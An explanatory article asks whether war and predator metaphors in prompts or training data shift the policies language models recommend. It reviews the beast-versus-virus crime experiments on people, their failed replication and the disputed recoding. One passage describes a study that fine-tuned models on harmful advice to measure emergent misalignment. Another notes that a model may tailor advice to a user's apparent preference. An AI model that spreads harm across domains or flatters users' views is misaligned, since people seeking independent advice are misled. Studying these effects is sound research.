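# Do conflict metaphors in prompts and training text change the solutions language models recommend?

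## What a metaphor frame is and how it could reach a model's answer

A metaphor frame is a metaphor that introduces an issue and may shape how people understand the rest of the text about it. Suppose an adviser has to propose a response to rising drug use in a city. One briefing begins, "Drugs have invaded the city, and it must repel them." Another begins, "Drug use in the city has risen, and it must respond." Both then give the same facts: overdose deaths went from 80 to 120 in two years, most of them in the eastern districts. The first briefing opens with a conflict metaphor, which describes something other than fighting in the language of war, combat or attack. The second is a neutral control, which omits the metaphor and serves as a baseline.

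People who read about a problem described as an enemy or a predator sometimes prefer harsher solutions than people who read the same facts under another metaphor. Language models are trained on text that people wrote, so the same wording might also affect the policy advice that people now ask them for. Few experiments have tested conflict metaphors on models directly, so much of the reasoning starts from research on people.

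### Source, target and entailment

Most of that research is based on conceptual metaphor theory, which Lakoff and Johnson set out in *Metaphors we live by* (1980, reissued 2003). They wrote that the essence of metaphor is "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". The source domain is the familiar thing a metaphor borrows from, such as war, and the target domain is the issue it is applied to, such as drug use.

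Lakoff and Johnson's first example is argument. English speakers talk of attacking a claim, defending a position, gaining ground and shooting down objections. The two hold that the metaphor extends beyond speech, since people who argue do treat each other as opponents and plan strategies. They ask the reader to imagine a culture that sees argument as a dance, in which the partners aim for balance and nobody wins. However, their evidence came mainly from English expressions, which show how people talk. An experiment is needed to show that a metaphor changes what people decide.

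An entailment is a conclusion that the source domain suggests about the target. *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (Lakoff and Johnson, 1980) gives a simple example. Money is a limited resource, so if time is money, time is a limited resource too. The article also divides war into parts. War has adversaries who hold positions, it proceeds through attack, defence, retreat and counterattack, it ends in truce, stalemate, or surrender and victory, and its purpose is victory. Applied to the drug problem, with the positions becoming a front line, these parts suggest the following.

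| Part of war | Counterpart in the drug problem | Solution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Smugglers and dealers, sometimes users | Arrests and longer sentences |
| Front line | The border, or the eastern districts | Customs searches, more police on those streets |
| Counterattack | Police action against the trade | Raids and seizures after each setback |
| Victory | A city without drugs | Elimination as the goal, with little credit for safer use |
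| Surrender | Tolerance of some drug use | Rejection of decriminalisation and supervised injection rooms |
| Truce | A settlement with users | Freedom from prosecution for those who enter treatment |

A metaphor carries over only part of its source. Lakoff and Johnson remark that time is like money, but there are no time banks. A metaphor also hides whatever does not fit it. People intent on winning an argument overlook the cooperation in it, and a city that treats drugs as an invader may overlook that most of the people using them are its own residents, some of them ill.

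The book gives the example of President Carter calling the energy crisis of the 1970s "the moral equivalent of war". The metaphor implied that there was an enemy, whom cartoonists drew in Arab headdress, and that the country should set targets, impose sanctions and make sacrifices. It also presupposed that the task was to get enough energy of the existing kind. This left no obvious place for the choice that the energy analyst Amory Lovins was then proposing, between "hard" sources such as oil, coal and nuclear power and "soft" ones such as sun and wind.

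The solution that fits a war metaphor can be a truce rather than the use of force. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on people, describes an experiment in which some participants read that the two parties in the US Congress were fighting a battle, and others read that they were playing political theatre. The congruent solution, meaning the one that fits the metaphor's entailments, was a truce for the war metaphor, forcing politicians to acknowledge their common obligations, and an end to round-the-clock media coverage for the theatre metaphor. The researchers knew which option fitted which metaphor from norming, in which separate participants rate the materials or answer options. Without norming, an experimenter who counts only harsh answers may miss an effect of the metaphor, or attribute to the metaphor an effect it did not cause.

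The neutral control also contains metaphor. Saying that drug use has "risen" is an example of what Lakoff and Johnson call MORE IS UP. A control can leave out the metaphor being tested, but it can hardly avoid all metaphor.

### Why logic does not demand the same answer

Psychologists often discuss metaphor frames together with equivalence framing, which states the same facts in logically equivalent words. In the standard example, which Flusberg and colleagues retell, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chooses between a programme that saves 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group sees the same programmes described by deaths. In the first, 400 people die for certain, and in the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Both programmes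 save 200 people on average. With the first wording, 72% chose the certain programme, but only 22% did with the second.

Unlike "Drug use in the city has risen", "Drugs have invaded the city" implies that the drugs came from outside, that somebody is bringing them in, and that the city is in danger. A reader who believes these claims has some reason to favour border searches. A model can therefore answer differently under two metaphors, or under a metaphor and its neutral control, without being inconsistent.

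Flusberg and colleagues go further and defend people who give different answers even under equivalence framing, because listeners reasonably treat a choice of words as a clue. For example, many people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". In one experiment the framing effect disappeared when the options said "exactly 200", though other studies conflict with that result.

A shift in recommendation under a conflict metaphor therefore does not prove that a person or a model reasoned badly. But both briefings contain the same figures, and the word "invaded" is not evidence about which measures reduce overdose deaths. If the recommendation still changes, the change rests on an unsupported claim implied by the metaphor, a guess about the person who wrote it, or the wording alone.

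### Two routes into a model

A language model is a program that continues text. In pre-training, developers adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples of the answers they want, and often also reward answers that human raters prefer. When a user types a prompt, the model computes its answer from the prompt and the weights, which normally stay fixed.

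A metaphor could affect a model's answer through the words of the prompt. To test this, a researcher gives both briefings to the same model and compares the recommendations. A metaphor could also act through associations the model learned from its training text. If newspapers have written about drugs as a war for decades, a model may tend to recommend policing even when the prompt is neutral. To test this, a researcher gives the same prompt to two models that differ only in the metaphors in their training text. The first route also depends on training, because the word "invaded" in a prompt can affect the answer only if the model has learned what usually goes with invasions.

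Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, changed the text that models were trained on. They further trained finished models on the raw text of 42,700 poems, a step called continued pre-training. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful advice in one subject and measured how far the harm spread to other subjects, which is known as emergent misalignment. In other runs they masked the metaphors in the harmful examples. The experiments studied metaphors in general, without singling out conflict metaphors, and measured harmful answers in general rather than which policies a model recommends.

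The same paper illustrates the prompt route with a diagram in which a model recommends jails after reading crime described as a "beast" and schools and jobs after reading it described as a "virus". The diagram borrows both metaphors from the best-known experiments on people. Hu and colleagues do not report how often models give such answers, so the diagram is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

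### Three explanations of a shift

If a model recommends police raids more often after the invasion briefing, the cause could be word association, a transfer of structure from war to drugs, or an inference about the user. Flusberg and colleagues describe counterparts of all three in people, which they call priming, schematic structuring, and pragmatic and speaker inference, and they add that several can operate at once.

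A metaphor could affect a model's answer through **word association**. "Invade" and "repel" occur in text near "troops", "border" and "force", so reading them may make a model more likely to use those words in its answer. If this is the mechanism, the metaphor need not apply to the issue. An unrelated sentence about a medieval invasion in the same prompt should also shift the recommendation about drugs, and the shift should be smaller when the answer options contain no military words.

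Association alone doesn't seem to explain how metaphors affect people's choices. Participants who merely supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a plain report on crime did not differ in the solutions they proposed. But shared vocabulary does seem to strengthen the effect. In the experiment that included the Congress problem, the congruent option had an advantage of 13.4% when the options repeated the metaphor's vocabulary and 7.8% when they did not, across four problems with various metaphors, not just war. Flusberg and colleagues interpret this difference as evidence that repetition helps people apply the metaphor to their choice. Association would also produce the difference, but the 7.8% advantage without repeated vocabulary is harder to explain that way.

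None of this shows that the same is true of models. Developers train a model to predict which words follow which, so association is a more plausible explanation for models than for people. Hu and colleagues explicitly leave to future work whether exposure to the words alone is enough to change a model's answer.

**Carrying over the structure of the source domain** means that the model treats the drug problem as having the parts of a war and reasons from them. For example, it might reason that there is an invader and invaders cross borders, so the border should be guarded. This kind of effect requires the metaphor to apply to the issue, and it should depend on the details of the source. An "invasion" should favour border searches, a "siege" should favour supplies and endurance, and a "civil war" might even favour reconciliation. Association predicts much less difference among the three, because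 they all come with war vocabulary. A structural effect should also persist when the solution that fits the metaphor is described in plain, non-metaphorical words.

Conceptual metaphor theory favours this explanation, which can account for some unexpected results. In one study that Flusberg and colleagues discuss, people who read about a man's cancer as a battle agreed more with fatalistic statements about the disease than people who read about it as a journey. The experimenters suggested that this was because battles can end in surrender.

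Metaphors also tend to influence people more when they come early, before readers have formed a view of the facts. The effect of position on models is harder to predict. In the usual design, a model encodes each word using only the words before it, so a metaphor can affect how the model encodes the overdose figures only if it comes before them. But the model answers after reading the whole prompt, so it can draw on a metaphor in either position.

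**Inferring what the user wants or believes.** A mayor who writes that drugs have "invaded" the city probably favours tough policing, and a model may fit its answer to that preference. People draw such inferences too. In one study, conservatives were less likely to oppose an environmental policy when the appeal for it suited a conservative way of thinking, because they took its author for a fellow conservative. That study looked at wording in general and did not test conflict metaphors.

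If this explanation holds for a model, a plain statement such as "I favour tough policing" should shift its answer as the metaphor does. The shift should also be larger after the model is trained on answers that raters prefer, since that training rewards attention to what people want. The metaphor's effect should fade when the user attributes it to somebody else, and may reverse when the user rejects it, as in "The newspaper calls this an invasion, which I think is absurd." If association explains the shift instead, the word should still affect the answer in both cases. Such a shift is ordinary helpfulness if the mayor wants a plan for a policy already chosen, but a failure if the mayor wants independent advice.

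### Measuring the size of a shift

An effect size is a measure of how large a difference is. Studies of metaphor use several, and the numbers are not interchangeable.

- **Percentage points** give the plain gap between two percentages. If 60% of answers recommend raids after the invasion briefing and 50% after the neutral control, the gap is 10 percentage points.
- **Cohen's *w*** measures differences between proportions. For two groups of equal size it is the gap divided by 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the proportion in both groups together. With 57.5% in one group and 42.5% in the other, *p* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.15.
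- **Cohen's *d*** measures the difference between two means in units of the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If support for raids averages 4.6 in one group and 4.2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2 in each, *d* is 0.2.
- ***d_z*** applies when the same person answers under both wordings, and divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. If support rises by 0.4 on average and the changes have a standard deviation of 1, *d_z* is 0.4.

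For two equal groups with percentages near 50%, a *w* of 0.15 means a gap of about 15 percentage points. This conversion fails when the percentages are far from 50%. A 10-point gap gives a *w* of 0.10 between 55% and 45%, but about 0.17 between 15% and 5%.

The last two examples in the list also describe the same average rise of 0.4 points on the scale, yet *d_z* is twice as large as *d*. People who favour raids under one wording mostly favour them under the other, so their changes vary less than their opinions do. The same holds for a model that answers a fixed set of questions under both wordings, so *d_z* from such an experiment can be larger than *d* from separate groups of people even when the underlying shift is no larger.

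## Crime as a beast or a virus: the original experiments

The best-known experiments on metaphor frames concern crime in an invented city called Addison. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on the city's rising crime and asked what Addison should do about it. The report described crime as a beast for half of the readers and as a virus for the other half. The beast group proposed more enforcement (policing and prison), while the virus group proposed more reform (education, jobs and welfare).

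The two psychologists first ran a norming study to work out which solutions fitted which metaphor. They recruited 28 people on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that pays people for small online tasks. Some imagined a real virus infecting a city, and all of them wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading, for example with a vaccine or a hygiene campaign. Others imagined a real wild beast preying on a city, and all of them wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it.

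"Beast" is a metaphor of predation and attack. In *When a bad metaphor may not be a victimless crime*, an earlier account of the first experiment, Thibodeau, McClelland and Boroditsky (2009) called it, more exactly, "crime as a predator". Like a war metaphor, it describes a dangerous opponent and favours force. But an animal has no army, makes no demands and cannot agree to a truce, and the people in the norming study called for hunting parties and animal control. Results for the beast metaphor may therefore carry over to war metaphors only in part.

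### From vivid wording to a single word

In the first experiment, 485 students at two Californian universities read one of two versions of the report. One began "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison" and later described crime as "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other began with crime as a virus infecting the city and later described it as "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest of the text was the same in both and consisted mostly of figures. Reported crimes had risen from 46,177 in 2004 to more than 55,000 in 2007, and murders from 330 to over 500.

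The students wrote their own solutions. Two coders, who did not know which version a student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement and reform. An answer containing both counted towards whichever had more suggestions, or half towards each if they tied. Enforcement made up 74% of the answers from students who read the beast version and 56% from those who read the virus version.

The size of this gap depends partly on how the answers were coded. The 2009 article by Thibodeau, McClelland and Boroditsky describes 463 students who read the same text and appear to be mostly the same people as those counted above. In that article, the researchers split every mixed answer evenly between the two classes. By that count, 31% of answers proposed reform after the virus metaphor and 20% after the beast metaphor, a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 18.

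In the second experiment, the two versions of the report now differed by only one word. One began "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison" and the other "Crime is a virus ravaging the city of Addison". Both then said that the city had once been "in good shape", that its "defense systems" had since weakened, and that it needed to regain its strength. The participants were 253 people recruited online. Of the answers from those who read the beast version, 71% favoured enforcement, compared with 54% for the virus version.

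About a third of these people proposed only a larger police force. Thibodeau and Boroditsky first counted this as enforcement, although some of these people may have wanted officers to deter crime or work with young people. The researchers had therefore also asked what a police officer's role in Addison was, and they used the replies to reclassify these answers. Enforcement then fell to 59% with the beast metaphor and 37% with the virus metaphor, which widened the gap to 22 points. However, people described the officer's role after reading the metaphor, so the wider gap may reflect its effect on how they saw the police as well as on what they proposed.

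The table gives the results of all five experiments from 2011, with the original coding. In the last two, "enforcement" means that people chose to investigate the police or the prisons.

| Experiment | Task | People | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid metaphor | Propose a solution | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| One-word metaphor | Propose a solution | 253 | 71% | 54% |
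| Word shown separately | Propose a solution | 236 | 64% | 65% |
| Metaphor in first sentence | Choose what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| Metaphor in last sentence | Choose what to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

### The word without the metaphor

The third experiment tested whether word association alone could explain the effect. Its 236 participants first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus", and most answered "animal" or "disease". They then read a report that opened with neither metaphor, only "Crime is ravaging the city of Addison". The two groups proposed enforcement equally often, and reclassifying the answers about the police made no difference.

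This experiment also gives a rough baseline. About 64% of its participants favoured enforcement, 7 points lower than after the beast metaphor and 10 points higher than after the virus metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that both metaphors influenced people. But the baseline comes from a separate group, and with samples of this size either gap could be due to chance. After the reclassification, the baseline is about 50%, compared with 59% for the beast and 37% for the virus. Only the virus gap is clearly larger than chance would produce.

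So the virus metaphor may have caused more of the difference than the beast metaphor did. A gap between "beast" and "virus" does not by itself show that a conflict metaphor like "beast" had any effect. The baseline was not fully neutral either, because its participants had just been thinking about beasts or viruses, and the report still said that crime was "ravaging" a city with weakened "defense systems".

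### What to investigate, and when the metaphor comes

People who write their own solution may put down the first thing that comes to mind. In the fourth experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky instead showed participants a full list of options, which could have reminded them of what they had overlooked. Participants picked one of four subjects to investigate before advising the city: schools and youth programmes, the economy, the police, or the prisons. Most people in both groups picked schools or the economy, but 40% of those who had read about crime as a beast chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of those who had read about it as a virus.

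Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that this could increase a metaphor's influence, because people who look for information that fits the metaphor will tend to find more support for it. They did not test this by following people through a longer search.

The fifth experiment used the same task and text but moved the metaphor sentence from the beginning of the report to the end. The effect disappeared, as 31% of participants chose the police or the prisons after reading the beast metaphor and 36% after reading the virus metaphor, a difference well within chance. A statistical comparison of the two experiments indicated that the metaphor's position mattered, although the participants came from two separate samples and were not randomly assigned to an early or late metaphor.

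### How the metaphor is supposed to work

Thibodeau and Boroditsky explain these results by proposing that the metaphor gives readers a framework for interpreting the rest of the report. A reader told that crime is a beast may take the city's weakened "defense systems" to mean too few guards, while a reader told that it is a virus may think of poor health or poverty. The two then form different pictures of Addison from the same details.

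They compare this with an older experiment by the psychologists Bransford and Johnson, in which people read an obscure description of washing clothes. People understood and remembered it well if they learned the topic beforehand, but learning the topic afterwards helped little.

In the fifth experiment, "beast" or "virus" appeared in the last sentence before the question and had no effect. This counts against the rival explanation that the metaphor merely brings a ready-made set of ideas to mind. If that were so, the metaphor should work best at the end of the report, when it is freshest. The result also counts against an objection to the synonym experiment, that people had stopped thinking about the word by the time they proposed a solution.

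The evidence for this account is incomplete, however. The 2011 experiments varied the metaphor's position only for the question about what to investigate, so they do not establish that a late metaphor leaves people's proposed solutions unchanged. Students in the first experiment also read mostly figures, with little ambiguous wording to interpret, yet the difference between the groups was about as large as in the second experiment. The stronger, repeated metaphors in their version may have compensated for the lack of ambiguous wording, but no experiment in the series separated the effect of the metaphors' strength and repetition from that of ambiguous wording.

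The one-word version also contained metaphors other than "beast" or "virus". Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) failed to replicate the effect. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, they point out that phrases such as "in good shape" and "succumbed to" are metaphors too, and that readers can connect them with either a beast or a virus. The experiment therefore shows the effect that changing one word can have when the surrounding text supports that word's metaphor.

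The 2009 article also includes a small computer simulation of how structure could pass from one domain to another. Thibodeau and colleagues trained a neural network on 36 short phrases about crime, predators and viruses, including one that linked crime to poverty as its cause. They then tested it on combinations that were not in the training phrases. The network produced the underlying causes of crime when they paired "crime" with "treat", a verb from the virus phrases, but direct responses to crime, a category that includes police and jails, when they paired it with "exterminate", from the predator phrases.

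The network could do this because it had learned similar internal representations for "treat" and "reform", and for "exterminate" and "fight". So a network can transfer structure from one domain to another without a programmed rule for metaphors. But the researchers gave the network the metaphorical verb, whereas nobody asked the readers how to "treat" or "exterminate" crime. The simulation makes the proposed mechanism more plausible but doesn't show that people or modern language models use it.

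### Choosing among listed policies

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, kept the one-word version of the report but asked people to choose the best policy from a list. A separate group of 35 people had rated each policy from 0 (purely reform) to 100 (purely enforcement). The average ratings were:

- More street patrols to look for criminals: 87
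- Longer prison sentences: 85
- Neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach: 59
- Welfare programmes and new jobs: 21
- Education reform and after-school programmes: 17

The researchers counted the first three as enforcement. They later recoded neighbourhood watch, which was close to the middle of the scale, as reform. Only two of the three main experiments included this option.

Before those experiments, 226 people read a version of the report with no metaphor and learned that one city official called crime a beast and another called it a virus. They then guessed which policy each official supported. 87% guessed that the official who called crime a beast supported an enforcement policy, and 40% guessed the same of the official who called it a virus. People could see what both metaphors implied, though less clearly for the virus.

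In the main experiments, 939 people each read only one of the metaphors and made their own choice of policy. Of those who read the beast metaphor, 42% put an enforcement policy first, compared with 31% of those who read the virus metaphor. The gap was 10, 13 and 11 percentage points in the individual experiments. If the beast metaphor only ever moved people toward enforcement, the overall gap means that roughly one reader in nine would have chosen differently after reading the other metaphor.

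The overall popularity of enforcement varied much more, from 19% in one experiment to 76% in another. Thibodeau and Boroditsky attribute this partly to the neighbourhood watch option and partly to differences in how conservative the participants were. The extra option can't be the whole explanation, because the two experiments that included it had enforcement shares of 76% and 39%. Those two also used different answer formats, with people dragging policies into a box in one and reordering a list in the other. A single group's percentage is therefore weak evidence about a metaphor, and it is more useful to compare groups that used the same answer format.

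*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) reports effect sizes of *w* = 0.17 and 0.15 for the two experiments with five options. The test statistics in the 2013 article imply somewhat smaller values. Cohen's *w* equals √(χ²/*N*), where χ² (chi-square) measures how far the answers depart from what chance would produce and *N* is the number of people. One experiment had a χ² of 3.90 with 171 people, which gives *w* = 0.15, and the other had a χ² of 4.34 with 353 people, which gives *w* = 0.11. For all three main experiments together, *w* is about 0.12.

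To repeat the study with two groups and an 80% chance of detecting an effect, an experimenter needs about 175 people per group if *w* is 0.15, but about 325 if it is 0.11.

### Do people notice the influence?

In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky also asked people to mark the part of the report that had influenced them most. In the four experiments with a metaphor, only 3% to 15% marked the metaphor. Most readers credited the crime statistics, which were identical in both versions. The results did not change when the researchers left out those who had marked the metaphor.

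People might have known that the metaphor swayed them but pointed to the statistics to seem rational. Thibodeau and Boroditsky raised this possibility in 2013 and tested whether people remembered the metaphor. In the two experiments with five options, people first chose a policy and then filled in the blank in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison". The researchers accepted close synonyms, such as "predator" for "beast", but only 47% of people remembered the metaphor. Of those who remembered it, 54% had chosen a congruent solution, compared with 56% of those who had forgotten it. In 2015 the same test on 1,123 people, including participants from the study by Steen and colleagues, again found no detectable difference.

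On this basis, Thibodeau and Boroditsky call the influence covert. Thibodeau told Scientific American that metaphors "subtly structure" how people understand an issue, without any conscious comparison between crime and a beast or virus. The memory test shows that people's choices can fit the metaphor even when they don't remember the word. But the test came after the choice, so a reader could have noticed the metaphor, used it and then forgotten it. If the metaphor had no effect, about 50% of choices would be congruent by chance. The observed rates of 54% and 56% are both close to that, so the test could easily miss a real difference between those who remembered the word and those who forgot it.

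The finding about the statistics is harder to dispute. The metaphor's effect appeared only when the researchers compared the two groups, and asking people for their reasons would not have revealed it.

### Metaphor compared with political party

The 2011 article gained attention partly because the metaphors seemed to matter more than political party. Across the four online experiments, 48% of answers from Republicans favoured enforcement, compared with 40% from Democrats and Independents. This 8-point gap was much smaller than the gap of 18 to 22 points between the metaphors in the second and fourth experiments. The 22-point figure, however, depends on the reclassified answers about the police.

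In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's later data, party made a larger difference than the metaphor, reversing their earlier result. In 2013, 55% of Republicans chose an enforcement policy, compared with 33% of Independents and 32% of Democrats. That is a difference of more than 20 points, while the metaphor made a difference of 11. In 2015, the gaps were 10 to 20 points for party and 5 to 7 for the metaphor. The researchers note that they designed the text to test a single word, and that speakers outside the laboratory can repeat and extend a metaphor, which may produce larger shifts.

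Republicans also seemed less affected by the metaphors. In 2013, describing crime as a beast rather than a virus raised support for enforcement by 12 points among Democrats and 13 among Independents, but lowered it by 3 among Republicans. Only 155 Republicans took part, too few to establish the difference from that study alone, but the difference became statistically significant when Thibodeau and Boroditsky added the data from 2011.

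Republicans may not be generally harder to influence through wording. In another study, more Republicans supported a carbon-reduction programme when its cost was called an offset instead of a tax, while Democrats supported it under either name. Flusberg and colleagues attribute the Republicans' answers about Addison to stronger existing views on crime, which led them to favour enforcement whichever metaphor they had read.

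## The failed replication and the reanalysis that followed

Between April 2013 and August 2014, Steen and colleagues ran the one-word version of the Addison experiment four times, and the metaphor did not change which policies people preferred in any of them. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that the effect was in the new data. They argued that Steen and colleagues had missed it by counting one of the five policies as enforcement when people had come to see it as reform. Both teams tested the word "beast", so their results apply only partly to war metaphors.

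### What Steen and colleagues changed

To find out whether the single word was enough without the report's other metaphors, Steen and colleagues wrote a second version in plainer language.

| Original report | Version without supporting metaphors |
|---|---|
| "ravaging" the city | "with disastrous effects on" the city |
| "in good shape", no obvious "vulnerabilities" | "secure", no "risks of decline" |
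| "defense systems have weakened" | "measures to maintain security have been less successful" |
| "succumbed to" crime | crime "increased at an alarming rate" |
| "regain its strength" | "improve its policies" |

They also added a neutral control, which began "Crime is a problem". Combining the three openings with two versions of the rest made six texts, and each participant read one.

The third change was to measure people's opinions before they read the report. In the first two experiments, people ranked the five policies from the 2013 study twice, first for the ten largest cities in their country and then, after reading the report, for the city it described.

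The first experiment was conducted in Dutch in the Netherlands. The country is too small for readers to believe in an unknown city with soaring crime, so the researchers set the report in Almere, a real city of just under 200,000 people, and scaled the figures down to 3,200 crimes a year. For the other three, they went back to using Addison and recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk. In the third, they dropped the opening ranking in case it had influenced the later one. In the fourth, they repeated the third with about four times as many people, because each of the earlier experiments had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect.

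### Four experiments without an effect

The main measure was the number of enforcement policies among a person's top two, from 0 to 2. It used the 2013 classification, in which neighbourhood watch counts as enforcement. The table gives the average score after reading.

| Experiment | People | "Problem" | "Beast" | "Virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Netherlands | 253 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 2. United States | 259 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
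| 3. No ranking before reading | 252 | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 4. Larger sample | 1,026 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.09 |

None of the differences between openings was statistically significant, and the supporting metaphors made no detectable difference either.

First choices in the fourth experiment can be compared more closely with the earlier work. An enforcement policy was the first choice of 189 of 358 beast readers (53%), 187 of 339 virus readers (55%) and 184 of 329 control readers (56%). The share was 2 points lower in the beast group than in the virus group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points lower to 5 points higher. The 2013 result, in which the beast group was 11 points higher, is well outside that range, but a difference of 4 or 5 points in the same direction is not.

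The comparison with the control is more relevant to conflict metaphors because it tests "beast" alone. Readers of the "beast" version were 3 points below control readers, with an interval from about 11 points lower to 4 points higher. Under this coding, calling crime a beast instead of a problem did not make people noticeably harsher.

In the two experiments that included a ranking before reading, the average score rose after reading from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. The increases were similar under all three openings. Steen and colleagues conclude that reading about crime moves people towards enforcement whatever the metaphor.

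That conclusion is less secure than the finding about the metaphors, because nobody ranked the policies twice without reading a report in between, and the two rankings concerned different places. Thibodeau and Boroditsky add that people who answer the same question twice may stick to their first answer for consistency, or change it because they think the experimenter expects a change. They also correctly point out that an experiment with random assignment needs no earlier measure to show that a metaphor caused a difference, but an earlier measure removes a good deal of noise. In the second experiment, people who had put an enforcement policy first before reading had about 14 times the odds of doing so afterwards as people who had not.

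Steen and colleagues also write that all three openings led readers to prefer enforcement. But three of the five policies counted as enforcement, so a person who ranked them at random would score 1.2 on average. The American groups as a whole scored between 1.08 and 1.15 after reading, slightly below that average. The researchers themselves suggest that a balanced list of policies would have been better.

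### Neighbourhood watch changes sides

Thibodeau and Boroditsky's reply depends on ratings of one policy, neighbourhood watch and community outreach. In their earlier norming study, 35 people gave it an average enforcement rating of 58.7 out of 100. In December 2014, the researchers asked another 242 people, whose average rating was 36.7. Ratings of the other four policies did not change significantly.

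The 242 people also chose the policy that best fitted each metaphor, and they matched neighbourhood watch to the virus more often than to the beast. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that opinion had shifted since the economic crisis and after news stories about race and policing in 2013 and 2014. They therefore recoded neighbourhood watch as reform.

They applied the new coding to two sets of data. The first covered the 350 people in the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues who had read about a beast or a virus in the original wording. The second came from a new experiment they ran, in which 526 people read the same texts and ranked the same five policies. The 876 people made these first choices.

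| First choice | "Beast" (423 people) | "Virus" (453 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Street patrols | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| Prison sentences | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Neighbourhood watch | 20.3% | 31.6% |
| Education and after-school programmes | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| Welfare and jobs | 23.9% | 17.9% |

When neighbourhood watch is counted as enforcement, 54% of those who read about crime as a beast and 61% of those who read about it as a virus chose enforcement. Thibodeau, Iyiewaure and Boroditsky (2015) acknowledge in *Metaphors Affect Reasoning* that this reverses their earlier finding. When neighbourhood watch is counted as reform, the figures are 34.0% and 29.6%, a difference in the predicted direction. The gap was 4.9 points in the data from Steen and colleagues and 5.1 points in the new experiment.

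Thibodeau and Boroditsky also object that the replication's main analysis combined people's first and second choices, although people probably think hardest about the first. But Steen and colleagues had also analysed first choices alone and found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky note that people favour options at the top or bottom of a list, and that Steen and colleagues do not report shuffling the options they offered. A fixed order could have made some policies more popular, but it should have done so equally under both metaphors.

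### Whether the recoding was justified

The recoding is defensible. Which policies fit a metaphor depends on how people understand them, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people who took no part in the experiments to judge the fit. They had also written in 2013 that neighbourhood watch looked like a more balanced option than patrols or prison.

Their strongest evidence, which requires no coding, is that readers of the beast and virus metaphors chose differently among the five policies. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. The evidence was weaker in the data from Steen and colleagues alone, where the difference would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. The metaphor probably did affect what people chose, but it is less clear that it affected how much enforcement they wanted.

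Thibodeau and Boroditsky knew which way the neighbourhood watch choices leaned before they decided how to count them, which counts against the recoding. They write that access to the replication data allowed them to "discover an interesting new pattern", which they then followed up with studies of their own. The recoding turned a gap of 7 points against their theory into a gap of 4 points in its favour.

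The first norming sample had only 35 raters. Their average of 58.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 50 to 68, so they had not clearly placed neighbourhood watch on the enforcement side. The later drop of 22 points is too large to be explained by the small sample alone, but it may not reflect a change in public opinion, because the later raters had just matched the same policies to "beast" and "virus". The option was probably ambiguous all along, since it describes a programme in which residents look out for criminals while the city does "community outreach". If so, the same doubt applies to the two 2013 experiments that counted it as enforcement.

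Almost all of the reanalysed effect comes from this one option. Among people who didn't choose it, 144 of 337 beast readers (43%) and 134 of 310 virus readers (43%) preferred enforcement. This check is rough because it excludes people based on a choice they made after reading the metaphor, but the results for individual policies are similar. Patrols were somewhat more popular with beast readers, as predicted, but so were welfare and jobs, which the norming study had matched to the virus. Support for prison and education hardly differed between the two groups.

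The statistical support for the recoded gap is also weaker than it first appears. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a *p*-value of 0.041, from a regression model that adjusts for age, sex, political party and experiment. A direct comparison of 34.0% with 29.6% gives about 0.16, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur in about 16% of such experiments if the metaphor had no effect. Keeping the two experiments separate in the calculation lowers the *p*-value to about 0.11.

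That model also allows the metaphor to affect men and women differently. In such a model, the metaphor's coefficient normally describes only the reference group, here women. For them it is −0.474, a shift away from enforcement after the virus metaphor. For men, the model adds 0.478, so the effect is almost zero. The figure of 0.041 is therefore not a test of the average effect. In addition, an automated procedure had selected this model from many candidates, and *p*-values calculated after such a search tend to be too small.

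If the true gap is about 4 points, neither team tested enough readers to establish it. An experimenter would need about 1,750 readers per metaphor for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 34.0% and 29.6%.

### A choice between two clear policies

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran an experiment that avoids the dispute over coding. They gave 521 people the original report and asked them to choose between more street patrols and education reform with after-school programmes. Of those who read the beast version, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read the virus version.

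This is better evidence than the recoded data, because it is clear which side each policy belongs on. The gap of nearly 8 points is also close to the 10-point gap in the one 2013 experiment without neighbourhood watch. But the result is less certain than the published *p*-value of 0.039 suggests. That value comes from testing whether people made the congruent choice more than half the time, and they made it 54.4% of the time. Comparing the two groups directly, the more natural test of a metaphor's effect, gives a *p*-value of about 0.08.

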